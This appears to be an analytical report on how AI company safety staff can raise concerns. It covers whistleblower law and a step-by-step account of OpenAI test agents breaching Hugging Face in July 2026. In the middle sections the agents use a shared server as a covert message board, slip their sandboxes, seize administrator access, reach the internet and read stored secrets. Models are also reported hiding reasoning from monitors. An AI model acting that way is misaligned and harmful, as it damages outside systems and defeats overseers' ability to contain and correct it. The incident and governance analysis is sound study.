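SB 53 gives its strongest protection to "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. These incidents include deaths or injuries after a company loses control of a model. A model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring also counts if this materially raises catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. Evaluation and containment teams probably qualify. LawAI thinks the definition of a covered employee could include anyone working on information security or only part of a safety team, and that a court may have to decide.

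Contractors do not qualify. An analysis from the California Legislature lists their removal among the amendments to the bill. This leaves a significant gap, because frontier companies often use contractors to test models.

A covered employee may report a violation of the law's transparency rules to the attorney general or a federal authority. The employee may also report a specific and substantial danger to the public from a "catastrophic risk", which means a foreseeable risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime by a model without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. An older Californian law lets employees outside the safety teams report violations too, but not dangers that break no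 law.

LawAI worries that the high threshold will discourage people from reporting, since nobody can confidently estimate how many deaths a new kind of risk might cause. New York, by contrast, protects workers who report a danger to even one person.

A report to the state is unlikely to stop a launch. LawAI finds that the attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene unless somebody has broken the law, and that the state's emergency office, which receives incident reports, has no clear power to make a company change course. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of the transparency rules, less than 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. The state can fine a company at most $10,000 for retaliating against a whistleblower, though the employee can also sue for damages.

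Taking a concern to Congress may be riskier than it looks, because LawAI doubts that members of Congress count as a "federal authority" under SB 53. *Grassley Probes Meta on Disclosures Alleging Company Disregarded Child Safety Risks* (2026), from Senator Chuck Grassley's office, describes an allegation that Meta fired two employees after they helped a Senate inquiry into child safety. Grassley asked Meta to say if it disagreed.

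European law offers broader protection. Article 87 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, applies the EU's 2019 Whistleblower Directive to reports of infringements of the Act. The directive covers current and former employees, contractors, and relatives who might suffer retaliation. Whistleblowers need reasonable grounds to believe their information is true. The AI Act also requires companies to evaluate their most capable general-purpose models and reduce serious risks, so an inadequate test could be an infringement.

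Unlike SB 53, the directive also protects some disclosures to the public. An employee may go public if an earlier report brought no appropriate action in time, or if the employee has reasonable grounds to believe that the public is in imminent or manifest danger. Recipients normally have seven days to acknowledge a report and three months to respond. The AI Whistleblower Initiative cites these deadlines in arguing that American law should have similar ones. EU countries apply the directive through their own laws, and an engineer employed in San Francisco may not be able to rely on it.

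The United States has no equivalent federal law. U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), which Grassley introduced that May, would protect people who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, even if no law is broken and the danger falls well short of California's catastrophic threshold. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) explains that it would also cover former employees and independent contractors. Workers who suffered retaliation could get their jobs back with double back pay, according to LegisLetter's *S. 1792*.

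In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September Grassley tried to pass his own bill by unanimous consent, which any one senator can block, but the bill was still pending in early November. *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that lawmakers still hoped to finish the defence bill by the end of the year. If neither measure passes before the current Congress ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to start again.

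A separate House bill, the FRONTIER Act, could affect California's existing protections. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported in September that the bill would replace state laws on frontier safety with federal rules. By November, according to Kasanmascheff, a revised outline generally left states free to enforce laws at least as protective.

### The press and resignation

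Press coverage can lead a company to reverse a decision quickly, as it did with OpenAI's exit agreements. OpenAI could rewrite those agreements at any time, but a company may release an unsafe model before a journalist who learns of the launch can check the story. A story published after the release could still lead the company to restrict or withdraw the model.

An employee who takes a concern past management takes a large personal risk. LawAI notes that SB 53 does not explicitly protect public disclosure, even when danger is imminent. A company may also treat a conversation much less public than a newspaper interview as a breach, as OpenAI did with the three safety researchers it fired.

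Someone who resigns gives up future pay, unvested equity and access to the evidence, and is still bound by confidentiality. They can usually criticise the company in general terms. Jan Leike did so when he left OpenAI, saying his team had struggled to get computing power, but by then the company was already disbanding the team. A threat to resign works better when many people make it before a decision is final. Such a threat helped OpenAI's employees get Altman reinstated in November 2023, though that dispute was about the company's leadership rather than a model.

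### A test cut short

Suppose an evaluator at a large Californian company plans 300 attempts to get a new model to break into a well-defended network. After the first 100 attempts fail, the manager ends the test because the launch is nine days away. The evaluator thinks this is too early but knows of no law that sets a minimum number of attempts.

The evaluator has a reasonable point, since an ability that shows up 1 percent of the time can easily be missed in 100 attempts but would probably appear in 300.

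The evaluator should first find out why the manager stopped the test. Another team may have run the same test on the same checkpoint, or engineers may have added a safeguard that makes the remaining attempts pointless. If the only reason was the launch date, the evaluator should then check the company's published safety framework. SB 53 requires large developers to comply with their own frameworks, so a company that promised to finish such tests before release may have broken the law. It may also have broken the law if its public report on the model claims 300 attempts, unless the claim was reasonable and made in good faith. In either case, the evaluator could report the matter to the attorney general with legal protection, without having to try the internal channels first.

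More often, a framework promises something like "appropriate" testing and leaves the number of attempts to managers. The evaluator would then need reasonable cause to believe that the model poses a catastrophic danger, and an unfinished test with no successes is weak evidence of that. The case would be stronger if the model had completed most stages of the attack in several of its failed attempts. An evaluator who cannot meet that standard can still raise the concern, but SB 53 might not protect them if the company retaliates.

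With nine days left, the evaluator's best chance is probably a short signed note to someone who outranks the manager and can delay the launch. It should say how many attempts the team planned and completed, what the team might find in the remaining 200, and how long they would take. A senior executive can agree to three more days of testing more easily than to a claim that the model is dangerous. The evaluator could also file an anonymous report, which the company would have to share with its directors within the quarter, but the launch would probably come first.

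An evaluator employed in the EU could file a report arguing that the company had neglected its duty to evaluate the model. The deadline for acknowledging the report would fall just before the launch, and the deadline for a full response almost three months after it.

### The November 2026 accounts

In November 2026, more than two dozen people familiar with internal debates at Anthropic and OpenAI told Axios that many employees no longer believed their companies' unreleased models could be safely released (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). They said the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some of the most advanced models reportedly hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

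Some insiders thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees also told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several felt executives no longer understood how severe the risks were.

OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. An Anthropic spokesperson said the company might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us", and cited a delay in the initial training of a recent model to allow more security work. Some of Mills' sources suggested keeping the most powerful models inside the companies. Anthropic answered that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which fits the public record, since internal models caused the July incidents. In the replies Mills quotes, neither company disputes that employees have these fears.

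This testimony is good evidence that serious concern exists at both companies. Two dozen people at rival firms are unlikely to share a personal grudge, and many employees own equity that could lose value if releases stopped. Their anonymity is not a reason to dismiss them, because they would have little protection if they gave their names.

But the companies employ thousands of people, and those who talk to a journalist may be more worried than their colleagues, so their accounts can't show what share of the staff agrees. Researchers at the two companies also know one another and read the same essays, so several sources may be repeating a single observation. Readers can't tell whether a source ran the tests or heard about them from someone else.

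Some of the claims are also easier to check than others. If a source says that a model hid its reasoning in a test, an embedded assessor could ask for the transcripts, count how often it happened and find out what managers did with the result. A fear that executives will put profit first is harder to check because it concerns decisions they haven't made yet. To show that executives had already put profit first, a source would have to identify a finding, the person who received it and the decision that followed.

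## The weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion, step by step

OpenAI's technical report on the July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face, released on August 26, describes much of what the company's staff noticed, when they noticed it and what they did next. It gives dates and often times to the minute, but it doesn't name the people who made the decisions.

The intrusion grew out of ExploitGym, one of the hacking tests that OpenAI runs on its models. Each agent was supposed to work alone in its sandbox, without internet access. But the agents shared one service, an internal server from which they downloaded software packages. They started leaving notes for one another on this server and later used it to get onto the internet. Some agents stuck on their tasks guessed that Hugging Face might hold the answers.

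Between July 11 and 13, agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories. An unreleased OpenAI research model, trained to be highly persistent, did most of this. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI sells to customers, played a smaller part. OpenAI says the agents' scores did not improve, because many agents were trying to satisfy a check that its grading program didn't make. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face caught and contained the attack and disclosed it on July 16 without knowing who was behind it.

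### Late May: a team sees the message board

According to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), investigators looked at roughly 1,200 agents and found that only a handful considered alerting OpenAI and none did. Staff therefore had to notice the problem themselves or rely on their monitoring tools.

The notes began during training, weeks before the July tests. On May 12 an agent that needed a missing file left a message on the package server asking others to upload it. Other agents found the message and added their own, turning the server into a message board. On May 26 agents used the server to reach the internet. Around the same time, according to OpenAI's technical report, "an internal team" saw an agent using the message board and instances of forbidden internet access.

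More than six weeks before the intrusion, one team had seen both behaviours that later made it possible. OpenAI has not said which team this was, whether looking for such behaviour was part of its job, or whom it told. The training runs continued. It isn't known whether the team could have stopped a run itself or would have had to ask the researchers who owned it.

The team observed the behaviour, but the record doesn't show exactly where the finding stalled after that. The team may have taken what was in its notes for a harmless oddity, or it may have understood the notes and told a manager who did nothing. Metz and Stone write in *OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* that OpenAI "knew" in late May that its models were getting onto the open internet. That is accurate for one team, but there is no evidence that anyone with the power to act knew.

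The delay may also have affected how the models developed. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, reconstructed events from OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference. In his timeline, OpenAI started training a new "highly persistent" model on June 11, which could read the messages earlier models had left. The description fits the model that led the intrusion, although Axios says testing of that model began on May 7. If staff had closed the message board within two weeks of the late-May observation, the new model would have trained without it.

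That might not have prevented the habit. OpenAI thinks its models learned to work together when it trained them with an official collaboration tool, and that they then looked for improvised channels on tasks where the tool was switched off. It later reviewed a training run that contributed to the research model and found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication had risen sharply as training went on. Closing the board would still have removed one opportunity to practise, and a team that knew about the behaviour in May could have looked for it in the next run.

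### June 27: on-call staff let the evaluation continue

On June 27 a security monitoring tool raised an alert about a port sweep, in which a program tries many network connections to see which are open. The staff on call traced the activity to an ExploitGym evaluation. They also found that agents were using the package server as a message board and to reach other parts of the network. According to the technical report, the staff "advised that stopping the evaluation run was not required".

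This finding came much closer to being acted on than the one in May. A tool raised an alert, and the people responsible for responding looked into it and considered a halt. But they misjudged what they had found.

They might have reached that conclusion for understandable reasons. Security staff who see a port sweep first want to know whether an intruder has got in. The source turned out to be OpenAI's own hacking test, where agents can be expected to scan things. Hacking tests tend to look like attacks, so stopping every test that did would soon have ended the testing.

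However, the test only required each agent to attack a program inside its own sandbox. When the agents exchanged messages through a shared server, they got around the separation that was meant to contain them. The responders had evidence of this, and if they had also known about the forbidden internet access in May, they would have had a much stronger reason to stop the run.

They probably also didn't know that agents had gained administrator access to the package server the evening before. When responders investigated the server again in July, they "this time" found signs of such access, according to the report, which suggests that nobody had found any in June.

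"Advised" is an odd word here because the on-call staff could stop the run themselves. It may mean that they gave their opinion to whoever owned the evaluation, who then decided, or it may be loose wording for a decision they made on their own. The difference matters for judging how much power they had, but it would not have changed the outcome on June 27, because they advised carrying on. Nobody on record asked for a halt that day, so managers had no such request to override.

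A halt might not have prevented the intrusion either. Agents in other runs were using the same server, and the notes would still have been there when testing resumed. The main benefit would have been time to investigate. Instead, agents kept their administrator access for another eight days.

### July 5: a security incident without its history

Late on July 4, the agents' traffic overloaded the package server and it went down. While restoring it the next day, responders found an unauthorised account and other signs that somebody or something had taken administrator control. They opened a security incident at 19:50 UTC, took the server offline, kept a copy of its storage and cancelled the agents' credentials. They had a replacement running, with the known weaknesses blocked, about five and a half hours after opening the incident. On July 6, OpenAI told the server software's maker about the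 flaw.

This was a fast and competent response to a break-in. But according to the technical report, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents did not know the message board existed or understand why communication between agents mattered.

OpenAI's public explanation has focused on the team that saw the board in May. The June alert makes the communication gap harder to understand, because on-call responders had identified the same message board only eight days earlier. Information had therefore not passed between teams, and apparently not between the people who handle alerts and their leaders either. A ticket that was quickly closed and forgotten would explain this, but OpenAI has not said what happened to the June finding.

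Without that history, the leaders were treating the problem as a flaw in a server, which a patch would remove. The wider danger was a group of agents that kept looking for ways to talk to each other and reach the internet, and a patch would close only the route they had found. Someone who understood that danger would have wanted to keep the tests off until OpenAI had changed the models' behaviour or was watching them much more closely.

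Rebuilding the server wiped the message board as a side effect, but the storage that responders preserved probably contained the evidence, because the agents had written their notes as files on that server. There is no sign that anyone read the notes at the time.

In the July 5 response, security staff took down a service that many research jobs relied on, within hours and with no recorded objection. This shows they had considerable power over infrastructure, but not that they could have kept the evaluations off afterwards.

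### July 7 and 8: the evaluations restart

OpenAI's blog post on the incident lists the rebuilt server under July 8. According to the more precise technical report, the new server went into service early on July 6 and hacking evaluations resumed on July 7. OpenAI therefore restarted the tests within about two days of discovering that agents had taken over the server.

It's unclear who approved the restart. A security leader may have cleared the evaluations because the known flaws were fixed, or researchers may have resumed them without needing permission. Whoever made the decision probably didn't have the earlier findings, so even a careful person could have gotten it wrong.

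By 00:06 UTC on July 8, agents had reached the internet again. That afternoon they wrote the first message on a new board. The technical report's timeline also includes three failed attempts on July 6 to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt server. Investigators may have found these attempts only later, but if someone had been watching for them, they might have served as a useful warning before the restart.

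The report describes no alert in the next eleven days that led staff to investigate, and the entire attack on Hugging Face took place in that period. This time the failure was in monitoring. OpenAI already had monitors that read models' chain of thought during many training runs and most internal coding work, but it had not applied them to these evaluations. It therefore ran tests with deliberately weakened safeguards and without one of its better ways to see what the models were doing.

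OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate is probably too favourable, because the company had by then used lessons from the incident to make the monitors better at detecting this kind of behaviour. Someone would also still have had to interpret an alert on July 9 or 10 correctly. People received the June 27 alert in time but let the run continue.

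### July 16 to 20: the link to Hugging Face

In its July 16 disclosure, Hugging Face attributed the attack to "an autonomous AI agent". OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer that wanted to know whether its own data was affected.

By then, different people at OpenAI knew that its agents had reached the internet without permission, that ExploitGym agents had been communicating through a shared server, and that agents had taken control of that server. Someone who knew all of this and read the disclosure might have asked whether the attacker was one of OpenAI's own agents. This is easier to say in hindsight, since many organisations run AI agents and the leaders who knew about the server believed they had repaired it.

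The alert that finally exposed the problem came at 12:03 UTC on July 19 and concerned unusual use of the package server's credentials. Responders traced it to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs at 17:37, more than five and a half hours after the alert, though the technical report says this happened "shortly after" they investigated it. During that time, agents read 956 of OpenAI's stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool, and created a new administrator account.

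On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside OpenAI and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with its own break-in. It had also found the name of OpenAI's server during its investigation. OpenAI learned of its part in the attack from this exchange, which Willison calls his favourite detail of the affair.

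From this point OpenAI acted quickly on its staff's findings. It blocked ExploitGym altogether, removed 22 administrator accounts that models had created, and announced its involvement on July 21. By July 23 staff had reported that every job using the research model's family was shut down, but on July 29 they found one more checkpoint and shut it down. Finding everything that was running took over a week, even with the whole company paying attention.

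On July 19 and 20, people noticed the problem, understood it and had the power to stop the tests. They were about a week too late to protect Hugging Face, and the hours between the alert and the first halt were harmful to OpenAI's own systems.

### What OpenAI's account leaves out

The public record gives some confidence that, in the weeks before the intrusion, different groups each knew part of how the agents were behaving but did not combine what they knew, and that on June 27 people who could have intervened judged that they didn't need to.

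It is unclear who had the authority to stop the training runs in May, the evaluation in June or the restart in July, or whether anyone asked for a halt and was refused. The technical report mentions no such request, but that is weak evidence that nobody made one. OpenAI wrote the report about itself, after a response in which outside lawyers played a central part, and limited it to technical lessons. OpenAI said it was still reviewing how it handles alignment incidents.

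Mowshowitz (2026), who blogs as thezvi, complained in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* that the report includes none of the reasoning of OpenAI's employees. This omission matters most for June 27. A few lines from the on-call log would probably show whether the staff hesitated, whom they advised and what they thought the message board was. The separate investigation by METR and Redwood doesn't provide this information, because its agreed questions concerned the agents' behaviour.

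In August, OpenAI promised to "clarify decision rights" for pausing activity, isolating systems and approving their return. Its rules on these points were probably vague during the summer, since a company with clear rules would have less reason to make such a promise. But this evidence is indirect, and companies also promise clarity after an accident because it sounds responsible.

### Why the warnings led nowhere

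OpenAI attributes the agents' behaviour to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events". Some tasks were apparently impossible, the models had learned to keep trying, and messages from other agents drew them away from their assignments. Ninety-three percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among the 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. The company also says that such behaviour doesn't fit neatly into the usual categories of safety or security incident, so recognising it may take several kinds of specialist.

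This fits June 27 and July 5 well. Both times, security staff dealt with the part of the problem that looked like ordinary security and missed the part involving the models' behaviour.

OpenAI also accepts some blame, conceding in the technical report that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". A similar sentence in the blog post published the same day uses "should have", which is a stronger admission because it implies that staff had enough information to act. Axios wrote more bluntly that OpenAI "missed and failed to act on several warning signs".

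The novelty of the behaviour doesn't explain why the evaluations restarted so soon, or why tests with weakened safeguards had less monitoring than routine coding work. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important. If researchers had argued for better monitoring before July, the gap in monitoring resulted at least partly from a choice about priorities.

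Some OpenAI employees have told WIRED about pressure to ship. Companies use evaluations like ExploitGym to decide which safeguards a product needs, so a long interruption to one can delay a launch. People in a hurry are more likely to close an alert once they have found a plausible cause. The pressure could also explain why monitoring had not reached every test.

But no evidence links pressure to move quickly to these particular decisions. OpenAI never meant to release the model that did most of the damage, so a release deadline for that model can't have been the reason. Any pressure must have come from other models tested on the same systems, or from a general habit of keeping research moving. To connect it with June 27, someone would have to know what the on-call staff were told about the consequences of stopping. Haste and the split in knowledge could both have contributed.

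The most serious accusations come from California, whose attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group in San Francisco Superior Court on November 16, 2026, for creating a public nuisance and breaking the state's Unfair Competition Law. He called the attack "the predictable result of an internal culture" that puts growth and fast development ahead of safety. According to TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures*, his office alleges that OpenAI kept testing increasingly powerful models despite evidence that its security measures could not reliably contain them.

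No court has tested these allegations. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) summarises one as a claim that OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs that its agents had escaped. These are very different failings, because ignoring a sign requires somebody to have understood it. The public timeline doesn't show that anyone in charge understood the signs before July 19, so it fits "missed" much better, at least for the leaders who handled the July 5 incident.

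The state also accuses OpenAI of discouraging employees from speaking up about safety, according to NPR. This allegation would change the interpretation of the late-May finding more than any of the others. If the team that saw the message board kept quiet for fear of the consequences, better alert procedures would not have helped much. Press accounts of the complaint don't connect the allegation with that team.

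OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI company has found. He pointed out that OpenAI had published a detailed technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified the organisations affected and strengthened its safeguards. He said it would continue to work constructively with the attorney general. NPR notes that Anthropic and Meta also found their systems had hacked into places they shouldn't have. This weakens the suggestion that OpenAI's culture was uniquely bad, but it doesn't explain why the tests went on after OpenAI's own staff saw warnings.

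Much of the complaint draws on OpenAI's disclosures, so it mostly adds a harsher interpretation of known events. An exception is the state's claim that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office at least 80 losses of control during testing. The state also accuses the company of stonewalling. According to The Vanguard USA, which cites CyberScoop, the complaint says OpenAI answered the state's subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", along with blog posts and redacted messages. If the case goes forward, the state may obtain internal messages that show who advised whom in June.

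### The changes OpenAI announced

OpenAI's plan has four parts: containment, monitoring, the training of its models, and incident response. The changes to incident response deal most directly with the missed warnings. The company is adding a protocol for misaligned behaviour to its existing AI Safety Incident Response Plan. Under the plan, OpenAI will:

- define which behaviours staff must escalate and how serious each one is, including attempts to get round a boundary and unauthorised coordination between agents;
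- make sure that someone assesses and passes on concerns from employees as well as automatic alerts;
- specify which safety, security and other teams must take part in a response;
- settle who decides to pause an activity, isolate a system, notify outsiders or approve a restart.

Each of these matches a failure in the timeline. If employees had had a route for reporting observations, the late-May finding might have reached someone who could use it. If there had been a list of behaviours that staff must always escalate, the on-call responders in June would have had to report the message board, whatever they thought of it. Alignment specialists could have explained why the messages mattered if they had joined the July 5 response. A named person responsible for restarts would at least have had to ask whether the agents might try again.

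OpenAI said it would do all four. It has not published the severity levels or said who holds the decision rights, so outsiders can't tell whether a member of the safety staff may stop a run over a research manager's objection. OpenAI said its Safety Advisory Group and the board's Safety and Security Committee were reviewing the work.

OpenAI tightened its monitoring further in August. It now requires chain-of-thought monitoring for all reinforcement learning training and all evaluations that involve tools and a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. This closes the gap in monitoring that had left out the July tests. Severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and whoever is paged may end the experiment. OpenAI is also working on software to stop an evaluation if nobody answers, and it eventually wants severe problems to trigger a shutdown without waiting for a person.

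Responders also need to be able to stop evaluations quickly. OpenAI is developing a tool that finds and halts them across the company by type of job, agent or test. It says the tool will stop evaluations "quickly and conclusively," which suggests that responders in July had nothing as good. That may account for some of the hours lost on July 19.

Other changes are meant to reduce the number of warnings. OpenAI is isolating its sandboxes more strictly and cutting their internet access. It is also changing its training to reward models for reporting that a task is broken or for stopping safely when they can't finish. This could have helped with the agents that got stuck on unsolved ExploitGym tasks, if the behavior carries over from training to a difficult test.

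The 30-minute limit for dismissing a severe alert as false has the clearest effect. If it had covered the July 19 alert, the runs would have stopped by about 12:33, roughly two hours before agents read the stored secrets. On June 27, the responders had confirmed that the agents were using the server to communicate, so they could not have dismissed the alert as false and would have had to pause the evaluation. But the rule covers only the most severe alerts, and a port sweep during a hacking test might not have qualified. That depends on the severity levels, which OpenAI was still working out when it published the plan.

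## How to tell a failed safety team from one that lacked power

The on-call staff who let OpenAI's evaluation continue on June 27 may have judged badly, or the company may have given them too little information to judge well. Retraining or replacing staff can help if they misread good evidence, but not if they never received it. Giving more authority to a team that doesn't understand what it sees would not help much.

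### Seven questions

An investigator should start with one finding and one date, because the same team may have a lot of influence over a release and none over a training run. The investigator can then ask seven questions, in order, to help locate the failure.

| Question | Answer that suggests the team failed | Answer that suggests management failed |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Was the risk in the team's mandate? | Yes, and nobody on the team looked | Managers had assigned it to no one |
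| 2. Could the team obtain the evidence? | It had access and didn't use it | Managers refused a specific request |
| 3. Did it recognise the danger? | Competent colleagues with the same information would have | Another team held the missing piece and had no duty to share it |
| 4. Did it tell someone who could decide? | It told nobody, or played down the danger | It had no route to that person, or managers had punished people who spoke up |
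| 5. Could it stop the activity, or only advise? | It had stop authority and good reason to use it, but didn't | It could only advise, and nobody had to answer |
| 6. Was there time? | It sat on the finding | Managers scheduled the work too late |
| 7. Did someone overrule it, and for what stated reason? | The objection was weak or unclear | The manager gave no reason, or one that ignored the evidence |

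The order of the questions matters because each answer limits what an investigator can expect of the team in later ones. For example, a team can't recognise a danger in logs that the company won't let it open. The investigator should still go through all seven questions, because the team and a manager may both be at fault, as when the team sends a vague warning to a manager who would have ignored a clear one.

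The reason for an override needs checking too. If an evaluator reports a finding about a model's hacking ability, an upcoming launch date doesn't address it, but the evaluator may have to accept an override based on another team's results from repeating the test on the final version.

Sometimes nobody is at fault. Suppose an evaluator estimates a 2 percent chance that agents will escape a test and recommends stricter isolation. A manager adds most of the recommended measures and explains in writing why the rest can wait, but the agents still escape. If the company runs 50 such tests, it should expect about one escape. An investigator might criticise a policy of accepting that risk 50 times, but the people on duty made a reasonable decision that turned out badly.

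### The Columbia inquiry

On February 1, 2003, NASA's space shuttle Columbia broke up while returning to Earth, killing its crew of seven. About 82 seconds after launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and damaged the left wing, which let in very hot air during re-entry. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) places as much weight on NASA's organisation as on the foam. The report is a good model for judging a safety team because the investigators had emails, duty logs, meeting transcripts and more than 200 formal interviews. The public has no comparable records about the weeks before the Hugging Face intrusion.

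Analysts noticed the impact on film the day after launch, and engineers from NASA and its contractors formed a Debris Assessment Team to estimate the damage. Under NASA's procedures, the group should have become a "Tiger Team" with defined duties and managers in charge, but nobody gave it that status. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, this left the engineers in "a kind of organizational limbo", with no guidance except the date managers expected their results. The team had the right people, so the unclear mandate was management's failure.

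The engineers couldn't tell from the film exactly where the foam had hit, so they wanted the military to photograph the wing in orbit. Staff asked for pictures three times, once on the second day of the flight and twice on the sixth. On the seventh day a shuttle manager asked the Defense Department to start preparing, but NASA cancelled the request within 90 minutes. Linda Ham, who chaired the team managing the mission, had asked several colleagues whether anyone had a "requirement" for pictures, but she never asked the engineers who were analysing the strike.

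A contractor's manager told one of the engineers' leaders that NASA would seek pictures of the damage only if there was a "mandatory need". The engineers thought the need was obvious, but they needed the pictures to prove that the damage was dangerous, and they couldn't get the pictures without that proof. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded that managers had reversed the burden of proof by making engineers show that the flight was unsafe, when engineers normally have to show that a flight is safe.

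The managers' reasons for refusing were poor. They thought the pictures wouldn't be clear enough, although nobody in the mission's chain of command had the security clearance to know what military cameras could do. Ham also worried that turning the shuttle for a photograph would interrupt its experiments. According to notes the investigators obtained, she said nothing could be done even if the pictures showed damage.

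NASA later studied whether that was true. It found that if managers had known of the damage before the seventh day, staff working around the clock could have had another shuttle, Atlantis, ready to launch by February 10. Columbia's crew could have made their air-filtering supplies last until February 15. Everything would have had to go right, but the investigators considered the plan feasible. Of the three requests, only the one on the second day left comfortable time to carry it out. The other two came a day before the deadline.

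The engineers made mistakes of their own. They estimated the damage with a program called Crater, which Boeing had tested on fragments no larger than 3 cubic inches. The foam was about 400 times that size. Crater predicted damage deeper than the thickness of the shuttle's heat-resistant tiles, but the engineers discounted the result because the program usually overstated the effect of small impacts. The analyst who ran it had used it only twice before and did not consult more experienced colleagues at another site. On January 24 the team reported that its analysis was highly uncertain but did not show a threat to the flight.

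By then the engineers had also stopped pressing for pictures. Rodney Rocha, one of the team's two leaders, had written an email calling the refusal "bordering on irresponsible", but he showed it only to a colleague because he didn't want to go over his managers' heads. The next day someone from mission operations offered to pursue the request another way. Rocha declined because he expected the shuttle's managers to refuse again. His team considered adding a slide about the pictures to its presentation but decided against it. Another official then summarised the team's analysis aloud to Ham's group, which asked no technical questions. The meeting's minutes left out the foam.

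NASA's safety staff had a role closer to that of an AI company's safety team. They attended the meetings about the foam but did not independently question what they heard. A safety manager at headquarters raised the pictures with two colleagues, including the agency's highest-ranking safety official, who left the matter to the shuttle's managers. These officials could at least have asked the engineers what they needed, so they were partly responsible for the failure.

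Much of it also came from their position. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that safety offices still got their money from the programmes they checked, an arrangement that government auditors had criticised in 1990. Shuttle managers in effect bought safety services, in amounts that depended on their budget. One official at the Johnson Space Center had so many overlapping roles that he was supposed to assess his own activities independently. Like a bank's risk officer with little standing, safety staff had trouble winning arguments. They couldn't do detailed analysis themselves, so the other side in a meeting nearly always knew more.

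NASA first told the investigators that any employee could stop an operation "at the mere glimmer of a problem", but they found that this "did not reflect reality". A task force had reported in 2002 that NASA had no truly independent safety function able to halt a critical part of a mission. The task force suggested giving safety staff one of three "keys" needed to approve a launch.

The board held both people and structure responsible. It wrote that some managers had failed in their duty to do whatever was possible for the crew's safety. It also criticised an engineer who simulated a landing with two flat tyres, because he sent his reassuring results widely but his most worrying one to only a few people. But it warned against thinking that new staff would solve NASA's problems, since an organisation shapes its employees' choices in ways they may not notice. In *Columbia Report Faults NASA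 Culture, Government Oversight*, board member Rear Admiral Stephan Turcotte described the shuttle's workforce as "good people".

Hal Gehman, the board's chairman, described the organisational cause as "the loss within NASA of its system of checks and balances", according to Warwick. Spaceflight Now reports that the board wanted to remedy this with an independent engineering authority that had no responsibility for schedule or cost. The authority would verify that a shuttle was ready for launch and decide what counted as an anomaly. The board also wanted NASA's safety office to have independent funding and direct authority over all shuttle safety programmes.

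People can too easily blame an accident on organisational structure, because every large organisation has some awkward reporting lines. The Columbia findings are more convincing than most because outside reviewers had criticised the safety staff's lack of independence in 1986, 1990 and 1999, before the accident.

### Why "no launch was ever stopped" proves little

A company may never have stopped a launch for safety reasons because its safety team is powerless, because its models were safe, because its engineers fixed problems before the final review, or because the team never objected. To tell these explanations apart, an outsider needs to know how many objections the team made and what happened to them.

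An invented example shows how much difference this can make. Suppose an outsider thinks a team is equally likely to have real power or none. Managers uphold 30 percent of the team's sound objections if it has power and 5 percent if it has none, perhaps because they already agreed. The team makes ten objections, and managers uphold none.

- With power, the chance of losing all ten is 0.70^10, or about 2.8 percent.
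- Without power, it is 0.95^10, or about 59.9 percent.
- The chance that the team has power is therefore 2.8 / (2.8 + 59.9), or about 4.5 percent.

With the same invented rates, other records would lead to quite different conclusions:

| Objections made | Objections upheld | Chance that the team has power |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 3 | 0 | 29% |
| 10 | 0 | 4.5% |
| 10 | 1 | 28% |
| 10 | 2 | 76% |

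In the first three rows no objection stopped anything, yet the chance that the team has power ranges from 50 percent to 4.5 percent.

The calculation assumes that the objections were sound. If they were so weak that even a powerful team would win only 10 percent of them, losing all ten would leave a 37 percent chance that the team has power. The calculation also assumes that managers judged each objection separately. If the team made the same argument ten times and managers settled the matter the first time, the ten refusals would count as little more than one, and the chance that the team has power would be about 42 percent.

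People also remember defeats better than quiet successes. Suppose staff recall the ten refusals but forget five other objections that managers upheld. Counting all 15 would raise the estimated chance that the team has power from 4.5 percent to more than 99 percent. A company therefore needs a log that staff fill in when they object, before anyone knows the outcome. The log should also record partial successes, such as a release that went ahead with tighter limits.

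Nobody has published real figures for how often managers at an AI company uphold safety objections, whether or not the safety team has power. So the calculation can't show whether any existing team has power.

### Common mistakes in assigning blame

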